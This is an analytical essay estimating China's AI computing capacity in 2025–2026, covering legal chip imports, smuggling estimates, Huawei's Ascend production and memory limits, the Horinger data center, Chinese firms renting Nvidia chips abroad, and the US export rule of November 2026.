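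The two totals may not describe the same chips. The 20 percent is a share of all the chips China has bought, but the supply count also includes rented chips. Chinese companies are unlikely to rent a million H100e and leave most of them idle. The better comparison is with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, and the estimates would then agree if 31 percent of those chips were at work. That's close to the top of the author's range, so it isn't absurd, but a method that can fit either total is weak evidence for either. The method's firmest result is that China's AI services and training runs need at least half a million H100e, if the workload estimates are about right.

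### The official Chinese figure

Chinese officials publish numbers that look much larger. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

The conversion to H100e depends on the kind of arithmetic. An H100 does about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, 1 with 16-bit numbers, and less than a tenth of one with the 32-bit numbers common in scientific computing. The official total could therefore equal 0.8 million H100e at 8-bit, 1.6 million at 16-bit or about 24 million at 32-bit. The 32-bit figure is more than the whole world had, so the total in the speech can't be for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit reading is the most natural for AI and would be close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips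 inside China.

That is mildly reassuring, but the official figure is inconclusive without a definition of what it counts. It may include old or idle chips, and it may omit smuggled chips that officials don't know about. National totals like this also normally exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Comparing the petaflops directly with an American total probably mixes different number formats and different sets of chips.

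### How wrong the totals could be

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for Chinese access, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's compute. The ranges for the parts are:

| Part | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 million | 0.46 million | 0.57 million |
| Smuggled | 0.19 million | 0.45 million | 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made | 0.56 million | 0.90 million | 1.10 million |
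| Rented abroad | 0.60 million | 1.03 million | 1.80 million |

The low ends of the four parts add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, which is almost exactly the range for the total. But the four parts are unlikely to all be at their low ends, or all at their high ends. If the errors are independent, the usual formula for combining them gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million, or 11 to 20 percent of the world total. The errors may not be fully independent, since a company that can't smuggle chips may rent them instead, but that would narrow the range further.

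The errors are also lopsided. Because people hide smuggled and rented chips, the true number of each could exceed the median estimate by far more than it could fall short. Some evidence suggests that smuggling was larger than ChinaTalk assumed. Epoch AI's range goes up to 1.6 million H100e, mostly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities detect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure refers to the power supply of whole data centers, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 per Blackwell chip, it equals 1.1 to 1.9 million H100e. Some of these chips probably arrived in 2026, after the period that the other estimates cover.

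Errors in measuring chip quality are harder to put a range on. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. New chips have improved faster in memory and in the links between chips than in arithmetic. That favors whoever has the newest hardware, mainly American companies and the Chinese companies that rent from them. China's large stock of H20s has the opposite effect. If each H20 counts as one H100 for serving users, ChinaTalk's total rises by about 1.3 million. The American advantage in serving could therefore be larger or smaller than the advantage in H100e, and published national totals don't show which.

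### Whether China's share is falling

Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell up to the end of 2025. By its figures, the combined share of the five American hyperscalers rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent.

It's less clear that China's access to compute fell in 2025. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies that it rose from about 6 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 20 million at the end of 2025. Over the same year, Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips rose from about 160,000 to 660,000 H100e, or from 2.6 to 3.3 percent of the world's stock, so smuggling made up for some of the decline in legal purchases. Chinese companies were also renting compute in large new data centers in Southeast Asia, but nobody has published estimates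 for successive years that would show the trend.

Keeping its share of the world's AI compute became much harder for China in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity added each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. The world added roughly 14 million H100e in 2025, so at that rate it would add 35 million in 2026 and have 55 million by the end of the year. To keep a 14 percent share, Chinese companies would need access to nearly 8 million, an increase of 5 million in one year.

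Huawei can't supply much of the compute China would need to hold its position. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300e in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's output would be at most 400,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, a twelfth of what China would need. The rest would have to come from imports, smuggling, renting and smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

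Pilz and Khan's US-to-China ratio of 8.1 to one is consistent with this. At that ratio, China's share can't be above 11 percent, even if no other country used any compute. Eleven percent of 55 million H100e is about 6 million, so Chinese companies could have doubled their compute in 2026 while their share fell. However, part of the apparent drop from 14 percent could come from the change of method, since Pilz and Khan's estimate is separate from ChinaTalk's.

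Demand is growing quickly as well. ChinaTalk calculated that if the use of AI in China grew fivefold in 2026, the country would need 11 million H100e at the same low rate of utilization. But that workload requires a minimum of about 2.3 million chips, fewer than ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies already had. If so many chips are idle, Chinese companies could meet much of the new demand by using them better. Otherwise, they will increasingly have to divide the same chips between serving customers and research.

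If China's share of usable compute was fairly steady through 2025 and dropped in 2026, and if compute is the main cause of the capability lag, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.

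## Where the chips inside China come from

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supplied about half of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, and legal imports and smuggling supplied about a quarter each. The US and Chinese governments both restrict legal imports. Chinese chip production depends on scarce memory, some of it foreign.

### Legal imports

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, the slightly weakened A800 and H800 until late 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e. That is nearly half of ChinaTalk's total for legal imports. The remaining 240,000 or so H100e were presumably mostly the three older chips, which were better for training because the H20 is slow at arithmetic.

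The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and sales never recovered. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The United States then lifted the ban, but China restricted imports, and for about a year Chinese companies received hardly any new Nvidia chips legally.

The H200 could have ended the shortage. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review to chips with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second and total processing performance under 21,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, compared with about 40,000 for a B200. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review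 Policy* (2026) explains that an American laboratory also has to test the chips before export. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China, and importers pay a 25 percent duty.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, each of which may reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). If all ten bought their full allowance, the purchases would total a million H100e, equal to more than half of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

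Beijing held the chips back because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. But most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

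The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 H200s, which is consistent with a handful of deliveries of 10,000 each. A stockpile of 600,000 would be worth $15 billion at that price. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of those chips as sold, or the two anonymous sources behind the figure may have been wrong. If the chips exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add about a third to the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

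The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in June and July 2026, before the first H200 deliveries, so legally imported H200s can't have helped train them.

Much larger sales to China would have changed its chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

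### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is a weighted average of two estimates, one that starts with the chips that left legitimate supply chains and another that starts with the sellers inside China.

The first estimate starts with cases from indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found in the company's data centers. Epoch AI discounts these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the total up to include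 undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The evidence for that one-quarter figure is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are 25 and 33 percent. If only 10 percent of smuggling is detected, the same cases imply two and a half times as much smuggling.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes there are 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

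Epoch AI took much of the second method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. The gap is wider in H100e, where Epoch AI estimates 159,000 and CNAS 103,000, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were A100s. The two chip counts are close, but CNAS's range is so wide that very different estimates would also fall within it.

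Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, about half of them Blackwells, for a total of 480,000 H100e. That is more than twice the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s China ever imported. Smuggling also replaced most of the arithmetic capacity that China lost when the H20 ban began. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by about $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, equivalent to about 49,000 H100e at the average H20 price per H100e. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to 44,000 H100e. China's supply of arithmetic capacity therefore barely fell, although it lost a lot of fast memory for serving users. This makes the H20 ban a poor test of whether compute matters.

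Smuggling may have become harder since then. The authorities have disrupted several large operations, and the American rule of November 2026 also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies. The government cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips, under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 is also about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second compared with 13.5 quadrillion. With about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, Huawei would produce about 1/28 as much compute as Nvidia, close to Epoch AI's rounded figure of 1/25.

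Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chips at 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's at 23 million, or 26 times as much. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress estimates at most 400,000 H100e for Huawei, but that figure would be 1.1 million if each chip were counted at its fastest, so the two estimates may not conflict.

Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more of them than it can make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

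### Why Huawei can't simply make more

Huawei has trouble getting enough memory and enough logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic.

American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter in its best process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits 224 million in the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei could compensate with bigger pieces of silicon, but a bigger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of phone-sized chips of 137 square millimeters are usable, only about 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter chips will be. For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank its two pieces of logic from about 665 square millimeters each to 400. As a result, the 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at only half the speed of an H100,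 while the older 910C, which used many pieces of logic from TSMC, reaches about three-quarters of the H100's speed.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the turn of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how little Chinese HBM there is:

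| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only one chip in six has Chinese HBM. Half of the chips have no HBM, so they are mainly suited to processing the user's input, which needs more arithmetic and less memory speed than generating the answer. The estimate of smuggled HBM is speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

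CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Analysts expect the number of silicon wafers it devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI projects the following output for Huawei:

| Year | Memory available to Huawei | Output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All the sources above | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
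| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM after a very fast expansion | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 1 percent figure for 2028 is probably too low as a forecast. It leaves out smuggled HBM and the slower memory that goes into half of this year's chips, although Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of that kind. Huawei has also brought forward some of its planned chips since it first published its roadmap (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei would do better by memory bandwidth, reaching about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone.

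More memory alone won't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much arithmetic out of each gigabyte, for nearly 200 times as much arithmetic overall. By 2028 the memory gap would shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to nine times because its chips keep getting faster, leaving an overall gap of about 100 times. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. It plans to release its first stacked Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship its own.

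The 2030 projection relies heavily on guesswork about Chinese factories. It is also the only scenario here in which Chinese production would be large in absolute terms, since 12 to 18 million H100e in one year is not far below the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its compute from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which shows how much power the computers inside can draw. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

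By this method, three buildings at Horinger are running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site at 1.475 million H100e on November 27, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent.

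Only two other Chinese sites in their search seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The largest American site therefore has roughly 14 to 18 times as much compute as its Chinese counterparts, a higher ratio than most estimates for the two countries as a whole. Horinger also isn't growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

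### Can Chinese chips train frontier models?

Training on Chinese chips is harder than you would expect from their speed alone. Thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others. Software determines how much of each chip's speed is usable, and Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software in general as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

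DeepSeek ran into these problems with its planned R2 model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since had more success. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, that takes 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800,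 which suggests they were Huawei's 910B or something similar. If those chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed, as Huawei reported for an earlier run, and lost some time to failures, the training would have taken about 33 days.

So the claim is plausible, though nobody outside Meituan has confirmed it. But 10²⁵ operations is only about half the rough estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. Meituan's work is good evidence that Chinese chips can complete a large training run, but weak evidence that they can produce a leading model.

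DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave potential investors a more favorable view of Huawei's chips in July 2026. In a leaked transcript of the meeting, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 of them, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham finds that this four-to-one ratio holds for serving users, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips, but that in training it does the work of eight to ten. DeepSeek could therefore use its Huawei chips to serve customers and to generate practice answers for its models, which is similar work, and save its Nvidia chips for the main training runs. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training for DeepSeek V4, but it isn't clear at which stage.

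Cunningham also estimates the compute needed for a model like Kimi K3. If Moonshot used about as much training text as Meituan, the final training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days, or 50,000 GB300s about five. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model, so Cunningham concludes that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. One such project could take up to a third of them, and Chinese companies also want the chips to serve users.

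Labs can probably train a model close to the frontier on Chinese chips, but only a few can do so at a time, and each attempt takes longer.

### Large linked systems and cheap power

Optimists about Chinese hardware argue for comparing whole systems rather than single chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent links 72 Blackwells. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the Huawei system is nearly twice as fast, because each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's speed but there are more than five times as many of them. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later.

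These systems help with models too large for a small group of chips, but they don't increase the supply of chips. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill about 3,900 systems of 384 chips, while Nvidia's would fill about 82,000 racks of 72. Any two chips in a CloudMatrix can communicate at full speed, but in the 8,192-chip system, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system down.

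The software gap may be easier to close. Chinese labs have few chips, so they have good reason to get the most out of Ascends, and every problem they report helps Huawei improve CANN. Nvidia improved CUDA in a similar way.

The optimists' second argument is cheap electricity. China can build power plants and data centers quickly, so it can run more chips that are less efficient. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts and cites the region's cheap land, cheap electricity and cool climate as advantages.

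However, China already has plenty of data center capacity for the chips it can get. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its capacity across all kinds of data centers at over 24 gigawatts, against a projected 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. The American lead is therefore about 2.3 to one in data center capacity, compared with about 11 to one in Pilz and Khan's figures for AI compute by location. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kilowatts per 950DT, so a gigawatt would power some 560,000 of them, nearly twice as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

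Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, which would cost about $75 million a year at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 1 percent of the data center's estimated $6.4 billion cost.

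## Renting AI chips outside China

Chinese companies also rent advanced chips outside China. Until November 2026, the US government let them rent chips that they couldn't legally buy. These rentals probably provided about a third of the compute Chinese companies used, and a larger share of the compute they could use to train frontier models.

### How a rental works

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from a local cloud company called Aolani, which obtains and runs the servers. In a rental like this, the customer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their training data and code, start a training run and download the finished weights.

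Customers can rent anything from a few chips by the hour to a whole cluster for years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. AI chips go out of date in about that time. A long contract therefore gives a lab most of what it would get from owning the chips, and the main difference is that a government can cut off its access.

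If ByteDance bought the same chips, the seller would need an American license, even if it bought them through a Singaporean subsidiary and kept them in Malaysia. Exporters had some reason to doubt this after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that the license requirement for overseas units of Chinese companies still applied, because it predated the Diffusion Rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

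Renting needed no license because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't consider it an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion that BIS issued in January 2009, 13 years before the United States first restricted AI chips, and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a customer who only uses a distant computer receives no hardware or controlled software. The May 2026 guidance didn't stop rentals either. Legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

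Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. BIS has little power over those chips because a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred other countries, where American authorities have a harder time monitoring them.

### The known deals

Reporters have documented a few large rentals:

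| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | H100e | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 90,000 | March 2026 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200 | 38,000 | December 2025 |
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | 6,000 | November 2025 |

The H100e column counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, the rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

The Aolani cluster consists of 500 racks with 72 chips each and costs more than $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Aolani had previously operated only about $100 million of hardware, so a single Chinese customer caused it to expand 25-fold. Nvidia said that it had no objection and that the deal complied with the export controls.

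Tan reports that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to rent chips in Japan. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, uses rented chips to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan also found that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

The table leaves out what may be the largest rental, a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute and uses a range for the cluster's size.

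The three deals in the table add up to about 134,000 H100e, a fifth of the lowest published estimate of what Chinese companies rent. The rest of that estimate comes from Johor, smaller or less certain reports, and guesses about undiscovered deals.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cassia King, in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gets the lower bound of 670,000 H100e from press reports of Chinese companies renting American compute. That alone would raise China's compute by more than 60 percent. King thinks the true number is probably close to this figure if the reports are accurate. But a total of reported deals leaves out the unreported ones, so it's more natural to read it as a minimum. (It could still be too high for the date it describes if some of the reported clusters weren't running yet.)

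King's upper bound on the compute that anyone could rent is about 9 million H100e. The estimate starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips in data centers that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and examining the unidentified buyers more closely lowers the figure to about 9 million.

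ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known or suspected group of rented chips, including projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The resulting median of 1.03 million H100e is about one and a half times King's lower bound from reported deals. There is little evidence for any particular multiplier. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing smaller cloud companies for access, but doesn't know how many of those companies agreed.

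Pilz and Khan project that Chinese companies will have about 670,000 B300e of rented compute at the end of 2026, a third of their total compute. In 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.7 million H100e, which would make the total about 5 million H100e, within the limit of 6 million implied by Pilz and Khan's national ratio. Converting at each chip's fastest arithmetic speed would make the total 14 million, far above that limit, so the 8-bit rate is probably the right one here.

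If ChinaTalk's and Pilz and Khan's estimates are both right, rented compute grew by about two-thirds in 2026 while the world's stock more than doubled. Renting would then have helped Chinese companies less in 2026 than in 2025, relative to what American companies were adding. But the two estimates use different methods, and the difference between them is smaller than ChinaTalk's margin of error.

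### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk warns that Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips for large training runs "due to latency requirements." Latency is the time data takes to travel from one place to another. If ChinaTalk were right, rented chips would explain little about how good Chinese models are.

However, the delay matters mostly between chips that work on the same model. Those chips exchange results many times in each training step, so engineers put them in one building or buildings close together. The chips in Aolani's racks can all be near each other, and the engineers could be anywhere, because they only send instructions and read reports. Light in a glass fiber takes about 22 milliseconds to cover the 4,500 kilometers between Johor and Beijing. That would be far too slow to train one model efficiently on chips split between the two places, but an engineer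 would hardly notice it.

Moving the data is also manageable. At about 4 bytes each, the 35 trillion tokens behind Meituan's LongCat 2.0 are 140 terabytes of text, which would take a little over a day to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Sending back the model's 1.6 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 20 minutes. Images and video would take much longer, but a lab only has to upload its data once.

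Press reports also contradict ChinaTalk's claim. Alibaba and ByteDance, which make the Qwen and Doubao models, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Tan writes that they seem to have relied primarily on these chips for their most advanced models. Neither the reports nor Tan's summary shows how much of each model's training took place there. But even if only the main training run did, distance didn't prevent it.

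A reader commented on ChinaTalk's article that China's limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than latency. A comment is weak evidence, but the argument makes sense. Most training text comes from the public internet, so a lab can send it to Malaysia without sending user records. Later stages of training may use people's conversations with a chatbot, and a lab with Chinese users may have to keep those in China. The same limits make it hard to serve Chinese users from Malaysia, even though the 45-millisecond round trip is short compared with the seconds a chatbot takes to answer.

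So it makes sense for Chinese labs to do their main training runs abroad and serve Chinese users at home. This split also suits the hardware, because the H20s and Huawei chips inside China are better at serving users than at training, while the rented Blackwells are among the best chips for training.

Rented chips make up a larger share of the compute well suited to training than of total compute. ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e inside China. Excluding H20s and Chinese-made chips, which are less suited to training, leaves about 0.7 million, mostly older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones. Rented chips, at 1.03 million, would then make up about 60 percent of the compute well suited to training. This estimate is rough. The share could be lower because Chinese companies use some rented chips to serve foreign customers, or higher because ChinaTalk doubts how useful smuggled chips are in large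 clusters, since Nvidia won't service them.

A few of these clusters are large enough to train a leading Chinese model. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. B200s are about as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run would take about a week on ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, about 17 days on Tencent's 15,000, and three and a half months on INF Tech's 2,300. Tan says INF Tech has orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. That seems too strong for the final run alone, but the experiments before it would use at least four times as much compute as the run itself, so the whole project would take INF Tech a year and a half or more.

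### Chinese models in other companies' data centers

Chinese labs don't need to rent chips for all their foreign users. When a lab publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model on its own chips and sell access to it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) found that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks also serve Chinese models from data centers full of American chips.

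Estimates of what Chinese companies rent don't include this compute, because the customers of those data centers aren't Chinese. But it saves Chinese labs from finding chips for those users. An American lab that keeps its weights secret has to own or rent all the compute its users need. The American advantage in compute for research could therefore be smaller than the national totals suggest, though nobody has measured how much serving work Chinese labs avoid this way.

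### Who can afford it

Tencent's contract comes to $80,000 per chip. If it lasts five years, Tencent pays about $1.80 an hour for each chip, whether or not the chip is in use. ByteDance can afford similar commitments. TechRepublic cites a report that it planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales.

The final run for a model like Kimi K3 would cost only about $11 million at Tencent's rate, based on 50,000 chips running for five days, or 6 million chip-hours. Experiments and failed runs would bring the project's compute cost to at least $54 million, which a well-funded startup could pay. Getting a contract is harder, because providers prefer customers who reserve thousands of chips for years. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would cost $184 million on Tencent's terms, and a startup that can't yet predict its revenue takes a big risk by signing such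 a contract.

The United States set no limit on rentals, which was an advantage for customers with a lot of money. Licenses for the H200 reportedly cap each Chinese buyer at 75,000 or 100,000 chips, depending on the report, but a company could rent as many of the better Blackwells as it could find.

### The rules since November 2026

The United States restricted rentals after leaks about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. BIS announced the rule on November 15, 2026, and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List on November 23. The list restricts American exports to the organizations on it.

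The rule requires a company to get a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It still doesn't treat renting as an export.

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, the same measure as in the H200 rules. This threshold equals about 760 H200s or 300 B200s, and the Aolani cluster is 120 times as large. A data center just below the threshold would need more than two years for a final training run like Kimi K3's, so data centers exempt from the new license requirement are useful for experiments and small models.

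A Chinese lab can't easily get around the threshold by renting 299 chips in each of 100 data centers. The rule counts data centers together if they share resources over a network, and a lab would need such a network to train one model across all of them. The lab could still use separate sites to serve users or run small experiments.

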